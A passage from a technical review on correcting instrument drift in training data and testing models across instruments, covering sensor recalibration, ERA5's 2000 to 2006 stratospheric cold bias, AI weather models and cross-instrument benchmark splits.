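Acetone concentrations ranged from 1 to 300 ppb. If they were spread evenly over that range, always guessing the middle would give an error of about 87 ppb, so after a year the old models were far worse than a guess. Updating them with 20 mixtures corrected this, but for aged sensors a new model trained on the same 20 mixtures did about as well. Starting from the old model clearly helped for a sensor from a new batch, where it halved the error.

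Schauer and colleagues also tried orthogonal signal correction, which needs no new samples. It removes the part of the signal that is unrelated to the concentration in the original data. The method cut the batch 2 drift error from 300.1 to 119.8 ppb but raised the error for a new batch from 70.5 to 108.1 ppb.

Some of the damage may come from the change in gases between calibrations rather than from drift. The second calibration left out carbon monoxide and ethyl acetate, which were in the first, and metal-oxide sensors react to many gases at once. The results also depend on which 20 mixtures the laboratory picks, and nobody has yet tested the method on field data.

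Twenty mixtures measured today show only the sensor's current state, which limits their use for correcting an archive. Applying the retrained model to readings from six months ago assumes that the sensor was already in its current state, while applying the old model assumes that it was still new. Readings taken in between need a compromise, such as gradually shifting from one model to the other, but this again assumes that the sensor drifted at a constant rate, so it handles sudden changes poorly.

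### Matching distributions without any reference

If there are no checks and no known samples, the only thing left to compare with is the sensor's own earlier data. Ali and colleagues, whose calorimeter model multiplies each cell's energy by an ageing factor, search for the factors that make the aged data look like the original data. The search alternates between two steps:

1. A small neural network, the critic, gives each event a score. Training pushes its average scores for the original and the corrected data as far apart as possible, with a limit on how steeply the score can change.
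2. The program adjusts the ageing factors to bring the two averages closer together.

The gap between the averages estimates the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the events would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The search needs no labels or matching pairs of events.

Ali and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated tracker with three detection planes, one of them shifted by 0.01. The error in the recovered shift stayed below 0.001 until the measurement noise was nearly as large as the shift. They then simulated 100,000 particles entering a calorimeter and weakened the busiest cells most. The recovered factors had a typical error of 0.018, compared with 0.056 for dividing each cell's new average by its old one.

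The search was better at finding the general pattern than the state of individual cells. When the simulation gave the cells random differences with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error rose to 0.047, so the search missed most of those differences. Many combinations of factors produce nearly the same distribution. Ali and colleagues present the method as a supplement to ordinary calibration, not a replacement.

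All of this assumes that the particles, gases or forests had the same distribution in both periods. The simulation guaranteed this, because the aged data were the original events multiplied by the ageing factors. Outside a simulation, as with Terra's forests, the readings can't show whether the instrument or the world has changed.

Suppose a city bans diesel cars, and average nitrogen dioxide falls from 20 ppb (standard deviation 8) to 15 ppb (standard deviation 6). The sensor hasn't drifted. The Wasserstein distance between the two years is 5 ppb, and dividing every new reading by 0.75 brings it to zero. The method therefore attributes the fall to the sensor losing a quarter of its sensitivity, and the ban appears to have had no effect in the corrected record.

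If the sensor has also lost 10% of its gain, its readings average 13.5 ppb, the fitted factor is 0.675, and the corrected average is again 20 ppb. Testing the sensor once at a known concentration of 20 ppb would have shown the mistake. It would have read 18 ppb, which gives a gain of 0.9, and dividing 13.5 by 0.9 recovers the true average of 15 ppb.

Using several channels gives partial protection against mistaking a real change for drift. If particles arrive with more energy, they penetrate deeper into the calorimeter, and fixed correction factors for each cell may not be able to reproduce the old pattern exactly. A distance that stays above zero after fitting is therefore a warning, but a distance of zero doesn't rule out a real change. The method is safest on data known from other evidence to be stable, such as collisions whose energies physicists already know.

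### Rules for a corrected archive

Researchers should keep the raw readings and store the correction separately. Hodson and Schwarz show that the checks and a few fitted parameters are enough to compute any corrected value on demand. They list the time of every cleaning and the value of every check among the necessary records.

Each version of the correction should have a number and the date of the last check it used, because each new check changes old values. The best available correction for the river thermometer's September readings was zero before its second check and 0.45 °C afterwards, although the readings themselves had not changed. Someone who retrains a model on data corrected with the new version needs to know that the model's inputs have changed.

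A model that will run on live data also needs a test on data corrected only with the checks available at the time. Corrections to the archive use later checks that aren't available for live data, so a score on the archive will be too good. In the oxygen test, this difference removed nearly all of the gain for three sensors.

Each corrected value should be recorded with the uncertainty of its correction. Midway through the river thermometer's year, a reading with noise of 0.1 °C and a correction uncertain by 0.17 °C has a combined uncertainty of 0.20 °C. Neighbouring readings share most of the correction's error, so it should be listed with the shared errors in the uncertainty budget.

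Finally, researchers should withhold some reference samples from the correction and use them to test it. If the operator had also checked the river thermometer in July and found an error of 0.05 °C, interpolation from the two January checks would have predicted 0.30 °C. The correction would then have made July's readings less accurate, and a test against the January checks could not have shown this. The withheld samples should cover different dates and places from the ones used for fitting, and the corrected data should match them more closely than the raw data does before anyone trains on it.

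## Training weather models on a record merged from many instruments

Nobody can clean and retest the thousands of instruments behind a global weather record, many of which stopped working decades ago. Weather agencies instead correct the readings by comparing each instrument with a physical forecast model and with a few types of observation that they trust more. The result is a gridded history of the weather called a reanalysis. Most AI weather models were trained on one reanalysis, ERA5, so any instrument error left in it was also in their training data.

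### Making ERA5

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5, which gives temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities for every hour since 1940. The grid has a spacing of 31 kilometres and 137 vertical levels. The software works through the record in 12-hour steps:

1. A physical forecast model runs forward from the last known state to produce a first guess.
2. The program calculates what each instrument should have read if the first guess were right, and compares that with what it did read.
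3. It adjusts the first guess to fit the readings, weighting each according to its uncertainty.

The adjusted state is called an analysis, and the next short forecast starts from it. The program also spreads each reading's correction to nearby places, over a distance set by the assumed pattern of forecast errors.

ECMWF also keeps the analyses it made for its daily forecasts, but these are harder to learn from. *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF* (Bell, 2026) explains that their grid spacing was about 100 kilometres in 1985, and that ECMWF updates the forecasting system once or twice a year, which can cause a jump in the data each time. For ERA5, ECMWF ran the 2016 version of the system over the whole period, so AI developers get a record with no gaps or changes of software version. *Operational global reanalysis* (Hersbach, de Rosnay and colleagues, 2018) reports that forecasts started from ERA5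 stay accurate up to a day longer than those started from its predecessor, ERA-Interim.

The observations used in ERA5 could not be held constant over time. They increase from about 17,000 a day in 1940 to 26 million a day in 2021. Weather satellites dominate from 1979, a new generation of microwave instruments arrives in 1998, and another type of satellite measurement becomes plentiful in 2006. Each change can shift the record even if the weather stays the same.

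### Estimating every instrument's offset

Most of the satellite data come from sounders, which measure the radiation given off by thick layers of air. Their readings can be wrong by several tenths of a kelvin (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). ERA5 estimates these errors with variational bias correction, which treats each instrument's offset as one more unknown to solve for along with the weather. In simplified form, the program looks for the weather and the offsets that minimise

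(change to the first guess)² / its variance + (change to the last offset)² / its variance + sum of (reading − expected reading − offset)² / reading variance

The program carries the offsets forward from one 12-hour step to the next, so they can change as an instrument ages. ERA5's real correction also varies with the viewing angle and the state of the air.

The same ambiguity that affected Terra's forests arises here. Suppose the air is at 210.0 K and a sounder with an offset of +0.5 K reads 210.5 K. Air at 209.6 K and an offset of +0.9 K would give the same reading. If the forecast model tends to be 0.4 K too cold, its first guess is 209.6 K, and the program chooses the wrong pair because that pair requires no change to the first guess. The corrected satellite data then match the model's cold first guess exactly.

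Deciding whether the satellite or the model is wrong requires observations from outside both. Meteorologists call these observations anchors, and the rule in Hersbach (2021) is not to bias correct them.

| Observation | Correction in ERA5 |
|---|---|
| Most satellite sounder channels | Offset estimated during assimilation |
| Highest-sounding channel | Adjusted only for viewing angle, and used as an anchor for the upper stratosphere |
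| Aircraft thermometers | A separate bias-adjustment scheme |
| Balloon thermometers (radiosondes) | Corrected before assimilation, then used as an anchor |
| Radio occultation | None, used as an anchor |

Radio occultation measures how much the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. It is a good anchor because it is based on timing, which atomic clocks keep very stable.

Radiosondes are weaker anchors because they need correcting too, and the choice of correction affects the record. ERA5's scheme adjusts a station's data by comparing them with data from reference stations elsewhere. ERA-Interim's scheme compared them with an older reanalysis that had already used that station's data. In the lower stratosphere, the two schemes' average corrections differ by up to 0.3 K in the mid-1980s and by much less from the mid-1990s. That difference alone could add as much as about 0.1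 K a decade to a 30-year temperature trend.

*Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* (Simmons, Soci and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where the correction removed part of a real warming. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put particles into the stratosphere, which warmed it. ERA-Interim's forecast model did not include the particles, so its first guess was too cold, and the correction program treated part of the warming as a change in the satellites. ERA5's model includes the particles, and its temperatures match balloon measurements better.

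Changing an anchor can be worse than keeping a poor one. In August 1998, ERA-Interim switched its upper-stratosphere anchor from one satellite instrument to another, and its global temperature near the top of the stratosphere jumped by about 5 K. ERA5 spread the change out by using both instruments for several years.

Some of the program's corrections compensate for a simplification in ERA5 rather than for instrument error. ERA5 assumes a fixed amount of carbon dioxide when it calculates the expected infrared readings. As the real amount rises, the instruments receive their signal from higher in the atmosphere, and the estimated offsets drift to compensate. ECMWF plans to use more realistic carbon dioxide values in ERA6, ERA5's successor.

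### Seven years that were too cold

ERA5's best-documented fault affects the years 2000 to 2006. ECMWF made the record in separate runs, and the run that started in 2000 used a pattern of forecast errors based on a recent period with many satellites. That pattern gave balloons less influence and spread their corrections over shorter distances. In the tropical Pacific, at a height of about 30 kilometres, the typical distance was 260 kilometres, compared with 425 kilometres in the pattern used for earlier years. There were too few balloons to correct the whole layer with these settings, and radio occultation data were still scarce.

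A small error in the forecast model could then build up. Bell reports that the model cools the lower stratosphere by about 0.025 K every 12 hours. If the anchors remove 20% of the accumulated error at each step, the error settles at 0.10 K. If they remove only 6%, it settles at 0.39 K. Bell gives the size of ERA5's bias as 0.4 K. The satellite data could not prevent this bias because the program had adjusted the data to match the cold model.

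The fault largely disappeared after the COSMIC satellites began supplying radio occultation data in 2006. ECMWF reran the reanalysis for 2000 to 2006 with the older error pattern and released the result as ERA5.1.

This error was a cold bias in the lower stratosphere, though Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) call it a warm one in *AIFS-SUBS*. Simmons and colleagues show that balloons measured higher temperatures than ERA5's first guess in those years. At a pressure of 50 hectopascals (hPa), about 20 kilometres up, ERA5 was mostly warmer than ERA-Interim in 1999 and mostly colder in 2000. The confusion may come from the satellites, to which ERA5 assigned too large a warm bias, or from higher levels, where the new error pattern raised ERA5's temperature by about 3 K at 5 and 7 hPa. Subtracting 0.4 K to correct the supposed warm bias would double the error.

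The mistake did not affect AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's AI model for forecasts two to six weeks ahead, because Schloer and colleagues replaced the faulty data instead of adjusting them. They used ERA5.1 for 2000 to 2006 at 300 hPa (about 9 kilometres up) and all higher levels, which make up 11 of the model's 18 levels. This cutoff is sensible because Simmons and colleagues could still see the effect of the error pattern around 300 hPa but barely at all lower down. Without the replacement, 7 of the 41 years of ERA5 in the model's first stage of training would have been faulty.

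Even with ERA5.1, Simmons and colleagues consider the merged record problematic for the global average temperature of the upper stratosphere, except in about the most recent ten years. At 3 hPa and at 2 hPa, the top level of AIFS-SUBS, ERA5 and the Japanese reanalysis JRA-55 still differ by 4 to 5 K in the final years of the comparison.

### What a model can learn about trends

A bias of 0.4 K in one layer does limited harm to a forecast for next week, but it can be larger than the temperature change over a decade of climate change. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight AI models on longer timescales. Every team had to train only on ERA5 from 1979 to 2014. Each model then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, so 2015 to 2024 was a test on unseen data. The models reproduced the historical climate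 as well as a conventional physical model did, but some underestimated the warming trend.

Henn and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth for scoring, though they acknowledged that observations poorly constrain some of its trends. A model that reproduced a false trend in ERA5 would therefore score better than one that got the real trend right. Errors in ERA5 are unlikely to explain why a model misses the warming at the surface, where ERA5's global trend largely agrees with other records, but they are a more plausible explanation for mismatches in the stratosphere.

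The 2000 to 2006 fault shows how a temporary bias can produce a false trend. Suppose a team trains on the original ERA5, and one layer is 0.4 K too cold in those seven years and correct in all others. A straight line fitted to that layer's temperatures from 1979 to 2014 then includes a false cooling of 0.05 K a decade. From 1979 to 2024, the false cooling is only 0.005 K a decade, because the cold years are near the middle of the longer period.

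The project also barred carbon dioxide as an input, because a model can use its steady rise as a clock and memorise when particular El Niño events happened. But sea surface temperature also rises over the period, and Henn and colleagues note that a model can learn trends from their correlation with it, whether or not the link is physical. If the sea warmed by 0.15 K a decade, a model could learn that the affected layer cools by a third of a degree for every degree of sea warming. Henn and colleagues also ran the models with the sea 2 K and 4 K warmer than observed, where this false relation would add 0.7 K and 1.3 K of cooling. The models did diverge from one another in those runs, but they would probably have done so even with perfect training data, because they had not been trained on such warm seas.

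Testing on 2015 to 2024 gives partial protection against such errors. Radio occultation anchored ERA5 throughout that decade, so a model that had learned the false cooling would tend to be too cold and score worse. But the score wouldn't show whether the network or its training data was at fault, and an error present in both the training and test periods wouldn't lower it.

ERA5's uncertainty estimate comes from the spread of ten parallel runs with random changes to the observations, sea temperatures and forecast model. Like the spread of an ensemble of networks, it leaves out any offset that the runs share.

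A model trained on ERA5 can learn how its atmosphere varies with the sea surface. To decide whether a learned trend is real, a researcher needs evidence independent of ERA5, and little exists for the stratosphere before 2006.

ERA6 should reduce the problem. ECMWF plans to estimate the forecast model's error along with the satellites' offsets, so that the error no longer ends up in those offsets. It will estimate the error from 2006 onward, when radio occultation provides a good reference, and apply that estimate to 1950 to 2006. This assumes that the model makes similar errors in the cooler climate of those decades.

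### Starting a forecast from a different analysis

Forecasters start an AI model trained on ERA5 from an operational analysis, which may come from ECMWF or the US Global Forecast System (GFS), because ERA5 arrives too late for live forecasts. The preliminary version is released after about five days and the final one after two to three months.

Schloer and colleagues list how ECMWF's current analysis differs from ERA5. Its grid spacing is about 9 kilometres, compared with 31 for ERA5, and it updates the ocean and sea ice together with the atmosphere, while ERA5 takes them from outside sources. The current analysis also changes with each new version of the system while the training data stay fixed, so the mismatch can grow.

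They dealt with this by fine-tuning, a further round of training, on ERA5 for 2015 to 2019 mixed with operational analyses for 2020 to 2024. Those analyses came from several versions of the system, which should make the model less sensitive to the next version. The drawback is that its skill now depends on the source of the starting state. For a forecasting competition that did not require this dependence, they kept a companion model trained only on ERA5. In weeks 3 and 4, it scored slightly ahead of ECMWF's physical model.

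Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, leave the AI model unchanged and adjust the starting state. Their method, DADA, works as follows:

1. Take the available analysis from six hours before the forecast starts, and add a small change to it.
2. Run the frozen AI model forward 12 hours.
3. Use a second network to convert the model's state at the forecast's start and six hours later into the readings that instruments would have given.
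4. Compare these with the real readings, and revise the change to reduce the difference.

Seo and colleagues tested DADA on five AI models, using 24 start dates in 2023. Forecasts started from GFS generally had larger errors than those started from ERA5, and DADA removed much of the gap, especially in the first days.

Two features of the test favour DADA. It used observations from up to six hours after the forecast's start time, which a forecaster would have to wait for. Seo and colleagues say they did not try to match the timing of existing systems. They also scored every forecast against ERA5, so moving a state towards ERA5's scale improves the score even where ERA5 is wrong. They similarly write that the advantage of starting from ERA5 reflects compatibility and does not mean ERA5 is more accurate.

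The second network can also conceal instrument error. It learns how the readings relate to ERA5, including each instrument's typical offset. If an instrument drifts after that training, DADA will change its estimate of the weather to fit the drift. Lieberman, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learned Observation Operators for Artificial Intelligence Weather Forecasting Models*, warn about the reverse problem, in which a network conceals an error in the weather model. In the earlier example, a physical calculation for air at 209.6 K would differ from the satellite's corrected reading of 210.0 K by 0.4 K, revealing that the model is too cold. A network trained on many such pairs learns to predict 210.0 K from 209.6 K, so the gap disappears. Lieberman and colleagues suggest training a network to predict the gap instead.

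### Learning from the readings themselves

A model trained only on observations would avoid both ERA5's faults and the mismatch at the start of a forecast. ECMWF is developing one, called GraphDOP. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) describes how it takes in satellite radiances and measurements from instruments such as weather stations, and learns to predict later readings of the same kinds. Given a place, time and viewing angle, the model can also predict readings where no instrument exists, which lets it produce a complete map.

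GraphDOP has no assimilation step and therefore no variational bias correction. Its training targets are instrument readings, so it learns to predict a particular satellite's readings, including their offset. A constant offset may do little harm, because the network can learn how one instrument's scale relates to another's.

Instrument changes after training are harder to handle because a trained network keeps the relations it learned, while ERA5 can revise its offsets every 12 hours. Recalibrating one microwave sounder on the Aqua satellite shifted its readings by about 0.5 K before ERA5 used them. A frozen network that received such a shift, with no information about the change, would treat it as warmer air.

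The size of the resulting error depends on the network's gradients. Laloyaux and colleagues computed these for a 12-hour temperature forecast at Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean, and found that the most influential satellite readings lay to the west, where the island's weather comes from. Each reading had a small effect, but a shared offset doesn't average out. If 400 readings each change the forecast by 0.001 K per kelvin, a 0.5 K offset in all of them changes it by 0.2 K.

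If a satellite launches after a network's training data end, the network has not learned a scale for its instruments. The version of GraphDOP that Laloyaux and colleagues studied was trained on data up to January 2022, ten months before the launch of NOAA-21, which carries a newer copy of a microwave sounder whose readings were in the training set. Operators could feed in the new sounder's readings as if they came from the older copy, but any difference between the two would cause forecast errors. They could also retrain the network once enough data had accumulated, or estimate the offset separately and subtract it, which would bring back part of the assimilation system.

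People also remove bad data. Hersbach and colleagues report that ECMWF temporarily blacklists observations that show signs of degradation, and that ERA5 benefits from this monitoring. A network trained on observations needs the same checks on its training archive and its live data. Laloyaux and colleagues also adapted a standard diagnostic that estimates how much each observation raises or lowers the forecast error. This diagnostic could help find a failing instrument, but it needs a trusted reference state to measure the error against.

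Laloyaux and colleagues trained this version of GraphDOP on a reduced set of instruments to study what it had learned, so its results can't show how well the approach forecasts. The evidence is better for replacing a single ERA5 variable. In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) kept ERA5 for the state of the atmosphere but trained on satellite estimates of rainfall. ERA5's rainfall comes largely from its forecast model's approximations, which produce too much drizzle and too little heavy rain.

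The new model, Laxmi, had 19.3% less error than ECMWF's AI model in one-day probabilistic rainfall forecasts, and 3.4% less at ten days. It produced 68% as many events above 50 millimetres a day as the satellites recorded, compared with about 30% for ECMWF's AI and physical models. It produced no events above 300 millimetres a day, while the physical model produced about 10% as many as the satellites recorded.

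Schmitt and colleagues scored the forecasts against the same satellite product that Laxmi was trained on, so part of the gain may come from learning that product's errors. They acknowledge that the product has calibration biases, though it ranks first among global satellite products in comparisons with radar and rain gauges. Laxmi still starts from ERA5, and they say it will need fine-tuning on operational analyses before it can forecast in real time.

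## Testing whether a model measures the same quantity on another instrument

The rainfall model Laxmi was trained on one satellite product and scored by its developers against the same product, so the scores can't be used to tell whether it would agree with rain gauges. A test can only find faults that differ between the training data and the test data, so whoever splits the data decides which faults the test can find.

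### What each split can find

*RainCheck* (2026) shows how much a model's measured performance can depend on the data split. One of its models predicts rainfall in Bangladesh using only the station and the date. The table gives this model's R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The last row comes from a different study, described below.

| Rows held back | Faults the test can expose | Published score |
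|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Memorising single rows | Rainfall model: 0.19 |
| Later years | Drift, new conditions | Same model: 0.08 |
| Whole stations | Reliance on local patterns | Same model: −0.01 |
| Whole instruments | Reliance on one unit's response | Gas classifier: 92% correct on one unit, 26% on another |

A random split puts other stations' rainfall on the test days into the training set, and a flexible model can use the date to look it up. Under that split, the date-and-station model ranked wet and dry days better than every model tested on later years, including those given the previous week's rain.

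Stricter splits can leak too. Sialelli and colleagues warn against splitting satellite data by Sentinel-2 tile, because neighbouring tiles overlap and the same ground ends up in both the training and test data. *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting disease with an electronic nose, keeps each patient's samples on one side of the split and tests on weeks far from the training weeks.

The effects of site and instrument are hard to separate when a model is tested at another site. Mercado-Velazquez, Escamilla-Ambrosio and colleagues (2026), in *How Accurate Are Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors?*, ran low-cost sensors at two London roadsides 1.6 kilometres apart. A carbon monoxide model's R² fell from 0.79 at its own site to 0.02 at the other, while a fine-particle model's fell only from 0.74 to 0.56. For carbon monoxide, the air and the sensor unit changed between sites, and so did the reference,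 because each site had its own mid-cost sensor to supply the labels. Swapping the low-cost sensors between sites for a month would help, because an error caused by a sensor unit would move with it.

Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues also removed the target sensor and retrained. A random forest for carbon monoxide scored 0.75 at the first site with all its inputs and 0.68 without the carbon monoxide sensor. Most of its skill came from the other inputs, including pollutants that rise and fall with carbon monoxide. Such a model can score well at its training site while relying little on the sensor it is supposed to calibrate.

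### Two models, two temperatures

In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Indrė Žliobaitė examines whether two models that pass the same tests also give the same reading. Her models inferred air temperature using the UCI Air Quality data, which *Calibrating chemical multisensory devices for real world applications* (2017) describes as a year of hourly averages from five metal-oxide sensors, recorded beside certified analysers.

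Both models are linear regressions that receive absolute and relative humidity. Model A adds the sensors aimed at carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and model B the sensors aimed at hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė trained them on the first 60% of the rows, skipped the next 20%, tested on the last 20%, and made four comparisons:

1. The mean squared errors were similar in both periods.
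2. Confidence calibration was similar. She built prediction intervals from the spread of the training errors, and both models' intervals contained the true temperature about as often as they should.
3. When she added random noise to the inputs, the errors grew at a similar rate.
4. She subtracted one model's prediction from the other's for each test hour. The size and sign of the difference changed systematically with the true temperature.

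Two models can tie on the first comparison and differ on the last. Suppose model A exaggerates every departure from 20 °C by 10% and model B understates it by 10%. At 30 °C, A gives 31 °C and B gives 29 °C. At 10 °C, A gives 9 °C and B gives 11 °C. Their squared errors are identical, but a record that switched from A to B would show a false 2 °C drop on 30 °C days and a false 2 °C rise on 10 °C days.

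Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable if every admissible realisation of the learning process gives about the same value for the same observation, in every context where the quantity keeps its meaning. An admissible realisation is any model that follows the stated training protocol and is meant to measure the same thing, such as a retrained copy or one that uses different sensors. She argues that no test of a single model can establish stability because, unlike error, confidence calibration or resistance to noise, it is a relation between models. When two admissible models disagree, she concludes that the measurement is not well defined, rather than that one of the models is right.

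### Does the argument hold?

The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim. Its code drops every row with a missing value in any column, including the hydrocarbon reference, which neither model uses. That column is empty for about 90% of the hours, so the study probably used fewer than 1,000 rows from the spring of 2004, with a gap of about a week between the training and test data. That gap is too short to show much about how sensors age.

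The two humidity inputs also nearly determine the target, temperature. Relative humidity is the water vapour in the air divided by the most the air could hold, and that maximum depends almost entirely on temperature. Air with 8.65 grams of vapour per cubic metre and a relative humidity of 50% must be at about 20 °C. A linear model can't divide one input by another, so it relies on the gas sensors to compensate, and A and B rely on different ones. The disagreement may come as much from the choice of a linear model as from learning in general.

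Random error could also produce the pattern. On its training data, a least-squares model's predictions rise on average by only R² degrees per degree of true temperature, which is the flattening seen in the one-input model. If A had an R² of 0.90 and B had 0.85, their predictions would move apart by 1 °C over a 20 °C range even if the sensors did not change. The paper gives the two models' errors only as bars in a chart, so a small difference in R² remains possible.

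The logical point still holds, but how widely it applies depends on whether an independent reference exists. Suppose a team compares one model with a traceable thermometer and finds it within 0.3 °C at every temperature and on every instrument the team will use. That shows the model measures temperature, and any second model that passes the same test can differ from it by at most 0.6 °C. The usual scores don't reveal the problem because they average over all temperatures. Plotting model A's error against temperature would have revealed its fault without a comparison to model B.

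Comparing models matters most where no such reference exists, as with grades of tissue. Agreement between models is then the only evidence available, and it can be misleading. Two models trained on labels that are all 0.7 °C too high will agree with each other and both be wrong. Žliobaitė accepts that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, and recommends checking agreement alongside the usual tests. Her practical advice is sound and takes little extra work. She suggests deliberately training several models, looking at how their differences vary, and preferring the more stable approach even if it is slightly less accurate.

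### Sending one sample to every laboratory

Calibration laboratories have a procedure for the same problem. In an interlaboratory comparison, the organiser sends one stable object, such as a thermometer, to each laboratory in turn, then measures it again at the end to check that it hasn't changed. Each laboratory reports a value and an uncertainty, and a common score compares them with a reference value:

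Eₙ = (laboratory value − reference value) / √(U²(laboratory) + U²(reference))

Each U is an uncertainty with a coverage factor of 2, and a laboratory passes if its score is between −1 and 1. A laboratory that reports 20.30 ± 0.20 °C against a reference of 20.00 ± 0.10 °C scores 1.3 and fails. If it had stated ± 0.40 °C, it would have scored 0.7 and passed, so the organiser or customer also needs to limit the uncertainty that a laboratory can state.

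The same score works for models. If A and B each have a stated uncertainty of ± 1 °C, their 2 °C gap at 30 °C gives a score of 1.4, which fails. At 22 °C the gap is 0.4 °C and they pass easily, so the samples have to cover the whole range of use. The formula assumes independent errors. Two models trained on the same labels share the labels' error, which cancels in the difference, so the reference value has to come from a source other than those labels.

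Microscopy comes closest to this design, because researchers can scan the same glass slide on several scanners. Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, scanned 48 slides on five scanners and cut out 480 matching regions. When they pooled all the images, the colours from different scanners overlapped so much that the scanners looked alike, but comparing the same region across scanners clearly separated most of them.

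One study measured how well a model that outlines tissue types agrees with itself when only the scanner changes. Across the ten pairs of five scanners, the average agreement was 84.9 out of 100 and the worst pair scored 75.6. Training the model on recoloured copies of the images, with a penalty for changing its answer between copies, raised these scores to 90.3 and 85.4. Accuracy on a separate, hand-labelled test set rose from 80.0 to 82.1. With a heavier penalty, agreement kept improving but accuracy fell, because the model could satisfy the penalty with a trivial answer, such as labelling every pixel as background.

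*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) reports better agreement for cancer grades. Three models graded the same slides scanned on three scanners, and their average agreement between scanners was 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were by a single grade. *UWarp* (2025), which scanned 50 slides on five scanners, found that a model's scores agreed better for whole slides than for small patches. However, averaging over patches can't remove a shift common to all of them.

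### Benchmarks for new satellites

Earth-observation benchmarks have mostly withheld wavelength bands instead of instruments. *GeoCrossBench* (Tamazyan, Vanyan and colleagues, 2025) reports a best average score of 61.3 when models trained and tested on the same bands, 56.2 when the test images had extra bands, and 22.8 when training and test images had no band in common. Only one of these changes is between real satellites, from Sentinel-2's optical images to Sentinel-1's radar. The others hide some of Sentinel-2's bands to imitate different satellites. A radar records something physically different from a camera, so the steep fall is weak evidence about the effect of replacing a satellite with a newer copy of the same design.

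Some models accept any set of wavelengths and should in theory work with any optical satellite. *Changing Modalities* (2026) notes that fine-tuning still specialises them to the sensor that supplied the labelled images. A team that chooses such a model for its flexibility has to repeat the test after its own fine-tuning.

### Withholding an instrument and a recalibration

The most direct test is to train a model without any readings from one unit, test it on that unit, and repeat this for each of the others. Choi and Kamruzzaman (2026) ran this test in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Ready for E-Nose Data?* on electronic noses built to be identical, each with eight metal-oxide sensors and exposed to the same four gases. A simple neural network identified the gas correctly in 90%, 92%, 52% and 26% of recordings from the four withheld units. The weighted average was 70%, but accuracy on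 the last unit was about what guessing would achieve (25%).

Retraining the network on other random splits did not reveal the problem. Its accuracy on the last unit varied by only 0.6 percentage points between runs, because the runs used different training rows but the same instruments. Combining the network with a general-purpose time-series model raised accuracy on that unit to 88% and kept all four units between 85% and 89%. The recordings come from a public data set whose makers ran the units on different days, so differences between days may explain part of the original failure.

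Four instruments are also too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if a model passes on all four, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for future units is about one half. Ruling out a failure rate above one in twenty at the same confidence level takes 59 passes in a row. Most teams will never have that many instruments, so they should report each unit's score and the worst one, not just an average.

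A second test withholds data from the month before and the month after a technician adjusts the sensor. The team trains the model only on earlier data, then compares its error in those two months. The season hardly changes between them, so a jump in the error points to the adjustment.

Longer windows are harder to interpret. At one London site, the carbon monoxide model's monthly R² fell from 0.79 in November to 0.23 in February. Every test month was colder and later than every training month, and Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the season from that of sensor ageing with their data. Extending the record into the following spring could separate the two, because a seasonal loss should reverse.

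### Injecting a known error

A team with only one instrument can still alter its recorded readings by a known amount and see how much the model's output changes. The altered copies keep their labels because the quantity being measured hasn't changed. The team should apply the alterations to the raw values, before any normalisation, and base their sizes on the instrument's uncertainty budget.

*RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of test on satellite images. It scales all bands up and down by 3%, 8% and 15%. The 3% change matches the calibration requirement for Landsat 8 and the goal for Sentinel-2 (whose formal limit is 5%), and the 15% change is a stress test. The benchmark also blurs images, shifts some bands relative to others and adds noise, then measures how far each model's score drops from its score on clean images.

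The results suggest that testing only one kind of error is not enough. The model that was given each image's resolution handled blurring best but was the most sensitive to gain on satellite images. Ranking the models by their response to gain largely reversed their ranking by response to blur. Several errors together lowered performance by up to 38 percentage points more than the worst one alone. Faruk and colleagues also applied gains to selected bands, because a gain common to all bands leaves NDVI unchanged and a model that relies on such ratios would pass a test of common gains too easily.

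The criterion for passing depends on the quantity being measured. As with Terra's forests, a reading that is 3% higher can come from a change in the instrument's gain or a change on the ground. A land-cover model should ignore both, but a model that estimates reflectance has to respond to both and needs the calibration record to tell them apart. Insensitivity to injected errors is therefore a fault in some models.

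Testing gain and offset one at a time can miss harmful combinations. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) searches for the changes that hurt a classifier most while staying within the experiment's stated uncertainties. It found performance shifts on the order of a percent that ordinary validation didn't reveal. This is a worst-case estimate and probably overstates the typical error, since nothing steers a real detector's drift in the worst direction.

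### Which reference to trust

Every score also depends on the reference instrument. In *Laboratory Evaluation of ARMIE, a Portable SPS30-Based Low-Cost Sensor Node*, Kloppenborg, Frederickson and colleagues (2026) put nine portable particle sensors in a chamber with burning candles, frying pancakes and cigarette smoke. They fitted the calibration on eight sensors at a time and tested it on the ninth. The correlation was 0.95 with a mid-cost photometer but about 0.5 with a pair of research instruments that measure particle size.

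The photometer and the cheap sensors both measure scattered light, so they can share an error, for example on candle soot, which scatters little light for its mass. The research instruments are imperfect references too, because converting their particle counts to mass requires an assumed density, and Kloppenborg and colleagues used the same one for every source. An independent reference should work on a different physical principle and have its own stated uncertainty. Weighing particles collected on a filter would have helped here.

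The European specification CEN/TS 17660-1 classifies gas sensors by their uncertainty relative to a reference. Mercado-Velazquez and colleagues couldn't apply it because certified uncertainties for London's reference stations weren't available.

### Setting limits for use and retraining

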